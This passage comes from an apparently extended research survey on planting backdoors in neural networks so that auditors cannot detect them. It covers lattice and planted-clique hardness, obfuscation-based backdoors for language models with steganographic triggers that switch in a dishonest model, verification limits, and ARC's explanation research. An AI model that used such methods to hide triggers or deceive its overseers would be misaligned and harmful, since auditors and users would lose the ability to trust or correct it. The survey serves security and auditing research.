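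A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Adding random noise of total length about 0.5 to an input spreads each neuron's angle around the circle, so the average of each cosine, and therefore of their weighted sum, shrinks to about 0.7% of its original value. Unless the sum is tiny everywhere nearby, it must then be negative at many points around an input where it was positive. An outsider who can query the network should therefore find an opposite decision after a few random tries, using a change of length 0.5, while the planter's key has a length of at least 2. The noise can also be confined to about as many positions as the key changes.

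The key also gives little advantage in the ReLU version. The average output is about 0.4 times the input's length, so a step of length 0.8 in almost any direction raises the average output to 0.51 and crosses the threshold without a key.

Goldwasser and colleagues compared their trigger with natural adversarial examples and called it far smaller. They relied on a general geometric result, which guarantees that, for any classifier, typical inputs lie within a distance of roughly √d from some input that gets the other decision. That distance is only an upper limit, and this network has much closer adversarial examples.

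The objection holds against the loan firm's business, because a customer with access to the network would have no reason to pay for the key, but it does not affect the undetectability theorem. Only the key holder can reverse the decision on every input with a single fixed change, and doing so requires no access to the network. An outsider who could efficiently extract such a change from the weights could use it to tell planted networks from honest ones, because honest networks of the required width almost never have one.

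The result shows that someone can have complete access to the weights and training data, and proof that the trainer followed the algorithm, and still fail to find deliberately planted structure. It does not show that the structure makes a fragile network any more dangerous. Bogdanov and colleagues' 2026 construction, for a different kind of adversarial example, has a provable strength far above one.

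The construction also covers few networks. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on a later lecture in the MIT course, describes the models in which anyone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor as "a limited class". Most modern training adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden layers of weights could survive that.

### The lattice assumption after November 2026

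A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. The starting vectors can be much longer than the spacing between the points. For instance, (7, 5) and (10, 7) generate every point with whole-number coordinates, including (1, 0), which is five times the second vector minus seven times the first. Finding such a short vector is easy in two dimensions but appears to be extremely hard in hundreds.

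The theorem assumes that at least one of two problems has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm. One problem is to decide whether a lattice's shortest vector is below a given length or longer by some polynomial factor. The other is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are all nearly as short as possible. The assumption has to rule out quantum algorithms because the reduction from these problems to CLWE uses a quantum computer.

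The theorem needs only the worst-case assumption that no fast method works for every lattice. An auditor who could detect planted networks would have such a method. Much of cryptography needs the stronger assumption that randomly chosen instances are hard.

Anthropic's lattice results, published on 30 November 2026, concern structured lattices, whose extra algebraic properties make encryption more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Generic lattices lack these properties. Before these results, the most practical attacks treated the two kinds alike. The new quantum algorithm exploits the structure, but gains an advantage only when the algebraic components are far larger than those in the deployed standards.

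The clearest statement about other lattices is in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. Anthropic had shared the results with several of them two weeks earlier. According to CIRG, Anthropic said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Other findings in the same collection strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured systems. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that those systems are secure against quantum computers.

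The cosine backdoor relies on an assumption about arbitrary lattices, so the published attack on structured lattices does not affect it. A fast method for one special family of lattices does not give a fast method for all of them. The assumption would be in doubt if someone extended the attack to lattices without the algebraic structure. CIRG expects improvements soon and asks whether they will make the structured standards easier to break.

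Two other developments could matter. CIRG mentions the first, a separate set of recent classical attacks that also target structured lattices. These attacks are slightly faster than exponential and rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. The second is the undisclosed discovery that prompted the US National Security Agency to urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had found the undisclosed weaknesses, and that these are separate from the lattice papers. The main post-quantum standards are built on lattices, so the agency's advice would be odd if lattices were the problem. Outsiders cannot confirm this until the companies publish details.

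Anthropic's failure to find an attack on unstructured lattices is stronger evidence of their security if its model searched thoroughly. CIRG has asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each. Until they do, it is fair to consider the assumption behind the cosine backdoor about as secure as it was in 2022, and perhaps slightly more so.

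### The planted-clique assumption

The ReLU version has a weaker foundation. The hardness of sparse PCA follows from the planted clique conjecture, which concerns hidden groups in random networks. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people know each other. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will probably have a little more than 30 members. If someone then secretly picks 100 people and introduces them all to one another, that group is far too large to be a plausible result of chance, so an observer with unlimited time could find it. Under the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the planted group when its size is well below the square root of the population, which is 1,000 in this example.

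A simple search takes less than exponential time. Because chance groups are so small, a searcher can try every set of a few dozen people and check whether it extends to a larger group, which takes roughly n^(log n) steps for n people. This kind of running time is called quasi-polynomial. Anthropic's attack on structured lattices caused concern because it ran in quasi-polynomial time, and such an algorithm has always been available for planted clique. A planter who relies on the planted clique conjecture therefore has a smaller margin of security against a determined auditor than the lattice version seems to offer.

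Researchers were still building on this assumption in July 2026, when Bogdanov and colleagues described a new backdoor for pre-trained image classifiers whose undetectability rests on the hardness of sparse PCA. The planted clique assumption does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it survives that hypothesis's refutation. But the main evidence for planted clique is that many capable people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis had the same kind of support.

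## Planted models that unlimited computing power cannot tell apart

An auditor with unlimited computing power could detect the cosine backdoor by finding the hidden layers in the weights. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues presented a construction that withstands such an auditor. An exhaustive search of one of their planted networks would find the planter's secret, but the same search of an honest network would also find secrets of that kind.

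### Which networks the construction covers

The networks have the form F(x) = g(Ax). The first layer, A, turns an input of n numbers into m numbers, and g stands for all the later layers, of which there can be many. The network must meet three constraints:

- The first layer consists of random draws from the normal distribution, produces far fewer numbers than it receives, and stays frozen during training.
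- The later layers roughly preserve distances. If two points are a distance t apart when they enter g, they are between αt and βt apart when they leave it. The ratio β/α is the distortion.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Most data meets the third constraint, since digital images usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255 and text is discrete. The first constraint is more restrictive. Engineers use random compressing layers to shrink data, because William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that such layers approximately preserve the distances between data points. But most networks, including large language models, train their first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the result extends to other random compressing layers, but have not proved it.

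The second constraint excludes ordinary classifiers. A standard ReLU neuron turns every negative number into zero, so it can merge points that were far apart. The network must use an activation function like the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. A layer that narrows also merges points, so every layer after the first must be at least as wide as the one before. A classifier that sorts clothing into ten types outputs ten scores, so its layers would normally have to narrow.

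The construction best suits embedding models, which turn an image or document into a list of numbers so that software can compare items by distance. Some researchers limit how much their networks stretch distances to guarantee that a small change in the input cannot move the output far.

The planted first layer would be just as hard to recognise in a network that broke the second constraint. But people without the key might then find inputs that the later layers merge, and the key might give its holder no advantage over outsiders.

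### What the key does

The backdoor key z is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1. To use it, the holder adds z to an input. The planter has chosen the first layer's weights so that, for every neuron, the weights multiplied by the matching entries of z add up to nearly zero. Adding z therefore barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers cannot amplify the difference much.

For example, suppose a neuron has weights 0.83, −0.41, 1.27 and 0.05, and the key is (+1, −1, −1, +1). Multiplying each weight by the matching key entry and adding the results gives 0.83 + 0.41 − 1.27 + 0.05 = 0.02. Adding the key to the input (3, 5, 2, 7) produces (4, 4, 1, 8), which changes the neuron's weighted sum from 3.33 to 3.35. Adding 1 to every entry instead would have raised it to 5.07.

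This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because a large change to the input has almost no effect on the output. Researchers call this an invariance-based adversarial example. Choi and Wu call such pairs of inputs "semantic collisions" and describe them as the dual of ordinary adversarial examples.

This key gives its holder less control than the earlier ones. In the loan example, it could not turn a refusal into an approval. The holder also cannot make two arbitrary inputs match, because the key only produces matches between inputs that differ by the key or a multiple of it. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that collisions could still cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems. Suppose an archive stores the embedding of each photograph and treats a photograph as unaltered if its embedding still matches almost exactly. The key holder could change every pixel and pass the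 check.

### Backdoor strength

The strength of a backdoor is defined as δ₁/δ₀, the ratio of two distances between outputs. Given any input, the key holder can find a different one whose output is within δ₀ of the original's. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm, even one given all the weights, has more than a negligible chance of finding two different inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other. If δ₀ is 0.001 and δ₁ is 0.1, the strength is 100.

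The definition has to restrict outsiders to efficient algorithms. Otherwise, an outsider with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ patterns of plus and minus signs and find the key, so no backdoor of this kind would have a strength above 1.

The four-weight example has only 16 patterns to try. With 10,000 input numbers and 100 neurons, a searcher must find one pattern that balances all 100 neurons at once. Some patterns reduce every neuron's total to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, of its typical size. The best known fast method, by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer, reduces the totals to roughly a tenth of their typical size.

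*Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025) provides evidence that this gap is real by proving that finding much better patterns is hard if standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Earlier evidence came mainly from the failure of known methods, and David Gamarnik had described a worst-case proof of this kind as the ideal in a survey.

Like the cosine backdoor, this one relies on an assumption about general lattices, but here the assumption is needed only to stop outsiders from finding a key of their own, not to hide the backdoor from auditors. A fast method for lattice problems would remove the key holder's advantage, but planted and honest models would be as hard to tell apart as before.

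### The two bounds

The main theorem says that a planter can modify any efficient training algorithm that meets the three constraints. The planter changes only how the first layer's random numbers come about and leaves the data and the rest of training alone. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

- the total variation distance between planted and honest models, with every weight included, is at most √(m/n);
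- the strength of the backdoor is at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion).

The first bound needs no hardness assumption and applies to anything that can be computed from the model. If honest models are 99% accurate and the distance is 0.03, planted models are at least 96% accurate. The pass rate of any other test also falls by at most 3 percentage points.

Bogdanov and colleagues illustrate the theorem with m = √n neurons in the first layer and a depth of n^(1/4) layers. The leaky ReLU constant is at least 1/100, and each later layer may stretch some directions up to 2^(n^(1/5)) times as much as others. An input of a million numbers then gives 1,000 first-layer neurons, about 32 layers and a stretching ratio of up to 59,000. The main term, 2^(n/m), is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The leaky ReLUs can reduce it by a factor of 100³² = 10⁶⁴, the uneven stretching by 59,000³¹ ≈ 10¹⁴⁸, and the remaining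 terms by 10⁶. That leaves a strength of about 10⁸³, even in a deep network with very uneven layers.

The distance in this example is about 0.03, or 0.08 with the logarithmic factor. It shrinks as networks grow, but much too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### Why planted layers look honest

An honest random layer already contains patterns that would serve as keys. With 100 inputs and 10 neurons, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sign patterns. A given pattern brings one neuron's total close to zero, within 0.2% of the total's typical size, with probability 0.0016, and all ten with probability 0.0016¹⁰. An honest layer therefore has about 140 such patterns on average.

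The planter picks a pattern and then draws random weights from those the pattern balances. Layers with more balancing patterns come up slightly too often, because more choices of pattern lead to them. If half of all honest layers had 90 such patterns and half had 110, the planter would produce the two kinds 45% and 55% of the time, for a total variation distance of 0.05. Most of the proof shows that the number of patterns varies little from one layer to the next.

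Planting leaves a faint trace. Balancing the weights against the key removes almost all their variation in one direction, which slightly reduces the sum of their squares. With a million inputs and 1,000 neurons, the sum averages a billion in an honest layer and about 1,000 less in a planted one. The sum's standard deviation is about 45,000, so an auditor who flags every below-average sum has an advantage of about 0.009. No test can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

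Unlike a negligible advantage, this one accumulates across models. If a firm planted a key in each of 10,000 models of this size, the combined shortfall would be more than twice the combined chance variation. An auditor would then have fairly strong evidence that the firm had planted keys, but not that any particular model contained one.

### Demonstrations on small networks

Bogdanov and colleagues built a working example with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their embedding model has a frozen first layer that turns 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using these embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. They added a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture looked noisy, but its embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding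 of a different boot was. To keep altered pixels within the valid range, they had to make the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

The demonstration shows that a model can satisfy the constraints and still be useful, but it doesn't show that the planted model is undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the total variation distance, and the theorem guarantees little at this size, since √(256/784) is 0.57. Honest layers of this shape contain patterns that reduce the neurons' totals to about a seventh of their typical size. A planter who wanted a much stronger key would have to use a pattern that honest layers lack, and an auditor with unlimited time could find it.

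The same trade-off affects Bogdanov and colleagues' measurements of strength. They planted keys in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 neurons, then ran three fast search algorithms against them. The planted keys reduced the layer's output to less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the algorithms' best results ranged from 0.03 to 0.13. The researchers put the strength at roughly a billion. But honest layers of this size almost never contain patterns this extreme. By the counting argument above, the best pattern in an honest layer with 10 neurons would give about 0.002, only about ten times better than the algorithms' results. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme keys lose the statistical guarantee. They think it plausible that no fast test could detect these keys, but leave that open.

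### A backdoor that consists of knowledge

An honest trainer and a planter could, by coincidence, deliver identical networks. Only the planter's would have a backdoor, because only the planter knows a key. An auditor with unlimited time could list all 140 patterns in the first layer, but could not tell from the weights whether anyone had known one of them beforehand.

A backdoor of this kind can therefore appear or disappear without any change to the model. If the planter destroys the only copy of the key, the network becomes equivalent to an honest one. A thief who copies the key has a backdoor too. An auditor checking for a backdoor has to investigate people and records to learn, for example, who drew the random numbers and whether anyone could have tampered with them.

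A captured key is good evidence of planting for the same reason. Subtracting an original input from its altered version gives z, as with the cosine backdoor. Since nobody can feasibly find such a pattern by searching, anyone who has one almost certainly planted it or got it from the planter.

Statistical undetectability also limits what a planter can hide. If every planted model has some property and the total variation distance is 0.03, then at least 97% of honest models have the property too. A planter could not hide a loyalty to one politician this way if honest training would almost never produce it, because an auditor with unlimited computing power could in principle find it. The planter can hide only their knowledge of a weakness that honest models share. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether the same approach could give a planter different or stronger kinds of control than collisions.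 To hide a property that honest models lack, a planter has to rely on auditors' limited computing power, as the cosine backdoor does.

### Proving who trained a model

The key also has a benign use as the proof of authorship mentioned earlier. The trainer reveals z, and the checker uses z and a list of zeros as the two inputs. Anyone who sees the proof can reuse it, so in this form it works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest combining it with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that someone knows a secret without revealing the secret. Such proofs often take a lot of computation to produce, but the researchers expect this one to be practical because the check is so simple.

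The proof of authorship and the backdoor key are the same list of numbers. A firm that uses this list to prove it trained a bank's model also proves that it can produce collisions in that model.

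## Obfuscation and the difficulty of proving what a network does

Backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read the weights have so far required networks with a random first layer. A backdoor based on a signature check works in any network, but someone who reads the weights can recognise it. An attacker could try to hide such a backdoor by obfuscating the network so that nobody can follow its inner workings.

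### What obfuscation can hide

An ideal obfuscator would produce code that reveals nothing a person couldn't learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Some programs output a secret when given their own code as input, so anyone who has an obfuscated version can get the secret by running it on its own code, however scrambled that code is.

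Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It applies to circuits, which are programs built from AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits. The rewritten circuit must behave exactly like the original. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time algorithm may tell the rewritten version of one from the rewritten version of the other. For example, one loan classifier might look up an applicant's religion and then ignore it, while another of the same size makes the same decisions without looking it up. After iO, no polynomial-time algorithm could tell which of the two it had been given.

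Someone with unlimited computing power could obfuscate this way without any cryptography. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that they could list every circuit of the same size that computes the same function and always output the first on the list. Two circuits of equal size that compute the same function would then become the same circuit. The difficulty is getting nearly the same effect quickly.

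The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. But Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that efficient iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, according to the survey in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). Roughly, iO hides anything that some other rewriting of a program, of similar size, would hide.

### Assumptions and running costs

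Garg and colleagues published the first candidate for all circuits in 2013. It and its successors relied on new assumptions that their inventors had made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, then proved that iO exists if four problems with long histories are hard:

- solving many linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small errors (a relative of the problem behind the cosine backdoor);
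- solving linear equations of which most are exact and a few, at unknown places, are completely wrong;
- recognising a certain product of secrets in the pairs of algebraic groups that some encryption schemes use;
- telling random bits from the output of a very simple pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.

The proof needs each of the four problems to withstand attacks that take up to 2^(n^c) steps, for some constant c above zero. This can still hold if some attacks are slightly faster than exponential, like those that followed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but a quasi-polynomial attack on any of the four would make it false. Anthropic's quasi-polynomial algorithm does not apply to the first assumption, whose equations lack the structure it exploits. A large quantum computer would break the third assumption using Peter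 Shor's 1994 algorithm, so this version of iO would not be secure against such machines.

Such obfuscators are hard to run in practice. One early line of constructions turned a formula of size s into an obfuscated program whose size grew as s to the power 10.92, so doubling the formula made the program about 1,900 times larger. Researchers reduced the exponent to 5, but that still makes a million-gate formula roughly 10²⁴ times larger. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) described the state of the art, after the result by Jain and colleagues, as "multiple days to perform pretty simple calculations".

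Obfuscation overhead has fallen since, mainly in special cases. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, attribute much of the remaining overhead to a nested encryption step that recent schemes repeat for every input bit, and they replace it with matrix multiplications. They still describe iO as "far from practical", and nobody is close to obfuscating a network with billions of weights. Suegami's team, which the Ethereum Foundation supports, is among the few trying to build a usable version. Its project page, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists a 2026 goal of obfuscation at 64 bits or more and shows the roadmap as 10% complete.

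### A backdoor for any network, if honest networks are obfuscated too

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows how a firm could use iO to hide a backdoor in a neural network. In the honest procedure, a firm trains a network by any method, converts it to a circuit, applies iO and converts the result back to a network. The conversions round some numbers, so the final network matches the original only approximately. A dishonest firm does the same but inserts a backdoor into the circuit before obfuscating it. If iO and one-way functions exist, the two resulting networks are computationally indistinguishable, even to an auditor who has every weight.

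A signature check alone would not be enough for this proof, because iO's guarantee covers only circuits that behave identically, and the circuit with the check differs from the honest one on inputs that carry a valid signature. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore add a second condition. The planter picks a secret seed, runs it through a pseudorandom generator and stores the output in the circuit. The backdoor activates only if the input contains both a valid signature and a seed that produces the stored output.

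The proof changes the planted circuit in two steps. The first replaces the stored number with a truly random one of the same length. If the generator is secure, no efficient auditor can detect the change. Since the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all numbers of that length, almost certainly no seed produces the random one. Without a matching seed, the backdoor can never open, and the circuit gives the honest output on every input. The second step swaps this circuit for the honest one. Because the two behave identically, iO guarantees that no efficient auditor can tell their obfuscated versions apart. An auditor who could tell planted models from honest ones would have to detect one of these two changes.

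The signature is there to stop copying, since a customer who saw the seed once could otherwise reuse it in any application.

The planter chooses what the backdoor does when it opens. It could force a single decision, or pass the input to a different model hidden in the same circuit, such as a dishonest version of a truthful chatbot. In a picture or a loan application, the planter can put the seed and signature in the last digits of the numbers. Text has no last digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides a message inside another message. A writer who chooses "big" or "large" according to a secret code conveys one bit, and enough such choices in an ordinary-looking prompt could carry the whole trigger. Their theorem assumes that a suitable steganographic method exists.

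The theorem's weak point is that it compares the backdoored model with an honest model that is itself obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that firms have reasons to obfuscate, because a network's weights can expose trade secrets and parts of its training data. But no developer releases models this way today, so an obfuscated network would attract attention at once, and an auditor can refuse to certify it. The theorem does not apply to the models that remain, though it does give a reason to be suspicious of claims of commercial secrecy where the stakes are high. Kalavasis and colleagues consider white-box undetectability unlikely for arbitrary training procedures. For example, if training is fully deterministic, anyone who has the data can repeat it and compare the weights.

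Someone planting a backdoor may accept a weaker guarantee than full undetectability. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Draguns and colleagues, who compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. No efficient auditor can produce the trigger, even with all the weights, but the construction does not fully hide the backdoor's presence.

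### Two constructions for image classifiers

In May 2026 two groups tried, without using obfuscation, to put undetectable backdoors in image classifiers of the kind used in practice. Both start from the idea Goldwasser and colleagues used for ReLU networks, in which the weights vary slightly more along one secret direction.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, compares a backdoored classifier with a reference model, which is the original pre-trained classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. It proves that, if sparse PCA is hard, any efficient auditor with access to the weights has an advantage in telling the two apart that shrinks towards zero as the layers grow wider. This advantage need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense. If the original classifier's decisions are also not too close to ties, the reference model classifies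 every input as the original does.

Eggen and colleagues object that the reference model does not occur naturally, because nobody trains a network and then adds noise to it. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the reference is clean by any behavioural standard and that a detector which rejects it is raising a false alarm. Their argument is somewhat convincing for a public website, where strangers post models without stating how they made them. It is much less convincing for an inspection, because the inspector can insist on the stated training procedure and count unexplained noise as a violation.

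The experiments covered only three published detection methods and small images. Across three network designs and three image datasets, the methods had an average advantage of 0.12, which corresponds to guessing right 56% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time. The backdoored classifiers were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. On 10,000 test images, chance moves measured accuracy by only about 0.3 points, so an auditor who knew the original's accuracy should notice the drop. The theorem applies to very wide layers and does not rule out such a drop at the sizes tested.

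Eggen and colleagues reduce detection to deciding which of two unknown distributions a set of weights came from. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this is infeasible in practice when the auditor has no clean model for comparison. Their backdoor relies on a secret direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, which they strengthen by changing the final layer. They tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on photographs and medical images, and none of five standard defences removed the backdoor without ruining the model. They also suggest that such channels already exist in trained networks and need only be found, but this goes beyond their experiments, in which they altered the weights.

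### Rice's theorem and the cost of checking a finite network

If searching for a backdoor can fail, an auditor might try to prove that a network has none. But Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The argument goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever approves a loan to Alice. Take any program that doesn't deal with loans, and add an instruction at the end that approves Alice's loan. The new program approves the loan exactly when the original stops, so the checker could decide whether the original stops, which Turing showed is impossible in general.

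Rice's theorem does not apply to a network with inputs of bounded size. Such a network always finishes, so it could in principle be tested on every input, and the only obstacle is the number of inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An AI agent that keeps notes and runs for months is closer to an arbitrary program, although its memory is also finite.

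Formal verifiers analyse whole regions of inputs at once instead of trying every input. A ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes which neurons output zero, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But k neurons allow up to 2ᵏ such patterns. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input in a region produces a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a fast general method would prove P = NP. Their program verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

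Later verifiers calculate bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer, and split the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose to give an answer. The bounds loosen quickly. For example, if two neurons always output the same number between 0 and 1 and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks each range separately can only bound it between −1 and 1.

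By the mid-2020s the best verifiers could handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but only for narrow questions, typically whether any tiny change to one picture alters its label. Even for networks trained to be easy to verify, they could certify only roughly a third of the CIFAR-10 test pictures when every pixel could shift by up to 8 steps out of 255. A certificate that a model has no hidden objective would have to cover every possible input to a far larger network.

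Someone can deliberately make a network hard to verify by planting cryptography in it. Suppose a verifier could quickly decide whether a given region contains an input that triggers a signature backdoor. An attacker could then forge a signature for a fixed application by asking whether any valid signature for it begins with 0, setting the first bit according to the answer, and repeating this for each remaining bit. A 512-bit signature would take 512 questions. If signatures are secure, every verifier must therefore fail or run for an impractically long time on some networks, and the planter can choose to deliver one of those.

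### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A backdoor key is a short proof that a backdoor exists, while a proof that none exists has to cover every input. In the obfuscated circuits, if the stored number came from the generator, the seed is a short proof of that. If the number is truly random, no seed exists and the circuit is harmless, but its owner has no comparable proof. A checker would have to trust her account of how she drew the number.

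A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Deciding whether a network has an input that produces a forbidden output is in NP, so deciding whether it has no such input is in coNP. If every network without such an input had a short, checkable proof of that fact, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

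The auditor's problem remains even if she has a trusted model for comparison. She would then want to show that the delivered network and the trusted one agree on every input. A single input on which they disagree would refute this, but deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in coNP. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) proves that this is also true for a strict form of equivalence between reversible circuits, in which every step can be undone.

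These results concern the worst case, and many pairs of circuits do have short proofs of equivalence. The security arguments for general iO lose a factor that grows exponentially with the number of input bits, but Jain and Jin removed that loss for pairs with such proofs, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* recounts. An honest developer might likewise design a network together with a proof that it has some property. The worst-case results mean that an auditor cannot count on having such a proof for a network that somebody else designed.

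### Explanations in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks mathematically, has proposed something between a proof and a guess. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if they could not yet prove it.

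ARC's 2025 conjecture makes this precise for reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the n zeros at the end of an input into ones.

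The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice. For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the checker accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. If the conjecture required 100%, meaning that the checker never accepted a circuit without the property, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Requiring only 99% allows explanations that fall short of proof.

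That allowance is a serious limitation when someone may have planted a backdoor. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. By ARC's estimate, it has about a 1/e (37%) chance of having property P, and a checker that must accept every circuit with P will probably have to accept this one based on its structure alone. It will then also accept similar circuits that lack P. Such errors are rare among random circuits, but someone planting a backdoor does not choose circuits at random. Even if the conjecture is true, it may give no protection against someone who builds a circuit to have a convincing explanation and one exceptional input.

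There is little evidence for the conjecture so far. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, though a particular checker might still look convincing. ARC researcher Eric Neyman reported that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the circuits with property P had obvious structure that explained it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

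Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. This version needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a pattern in the outputs would not be a coincidence. They found that very wide random networks have this property exactly when the neurons' activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU fails because it never outputs a negative number, so the outputs for different inputs become more similar as layers are added. Subtracting about 0.4 from each neuron's output fixes this. Their calculation omits some small effects of finite width and covers only untrained networks. They argue that if the conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable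 structure, and that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a more practical aim, which is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as well as random sampling could. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to observe it once. Someone who knew about the conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC reports algorithms that match or beat sampling for some random networks, but this is harder for trained ones. Estimating the average is also a poor way to detect a planted trigger, which can be too rare to affect it.

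*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), concedes that if someone could cryptographically obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record a network's structure while training creates it. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

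### A statement to prove

Even a perfect verifier would need a precise statement of the property to check. Existing verifiers check formulas, such as "for every picture within this distance of that one, the score for 'stop sign' is the highest". Nobody has written such a formula for "this model has no hidden objective".

The obvious substitutes are all incomplete. An auditor could ask for proof that the model agrees with a trusted one on every input, but anyone who has a trusted model of equal ability can use that instead. She could ask for proof that swapping the names of two politicians never changes the model's advice. This property can be stated formally, and checking it might expose a crude loyalty of the kind that Lamerton and Roger planted. But an honest model would fail the test, because the two politicians hold different offices and have done different things, and a disloyal model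 might pass by recognising its favourite from a description without a name. Banning particular outputs is also insufficient, because a model can serve someone through advice that is harmless in isolation but may be harmful as a pattern over thousands of decisions.

ARC's plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC has spent very little time on this recently, and calls it the most neglected part of the agenda.

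## Catching a trigger at the moment it is used

A bank that cannot prove its loan model is free of backdoors can still try to catch a trigger when a customer submits one, by checking each application as it arrives and passing suspicious ones to a human. The theorems about undetectable backdoors do not rule this out, because the auditor in those theorems has a model but no trigger to examine. A bank that receives a trigger has both, though it does not yet know that the application is a trigger.

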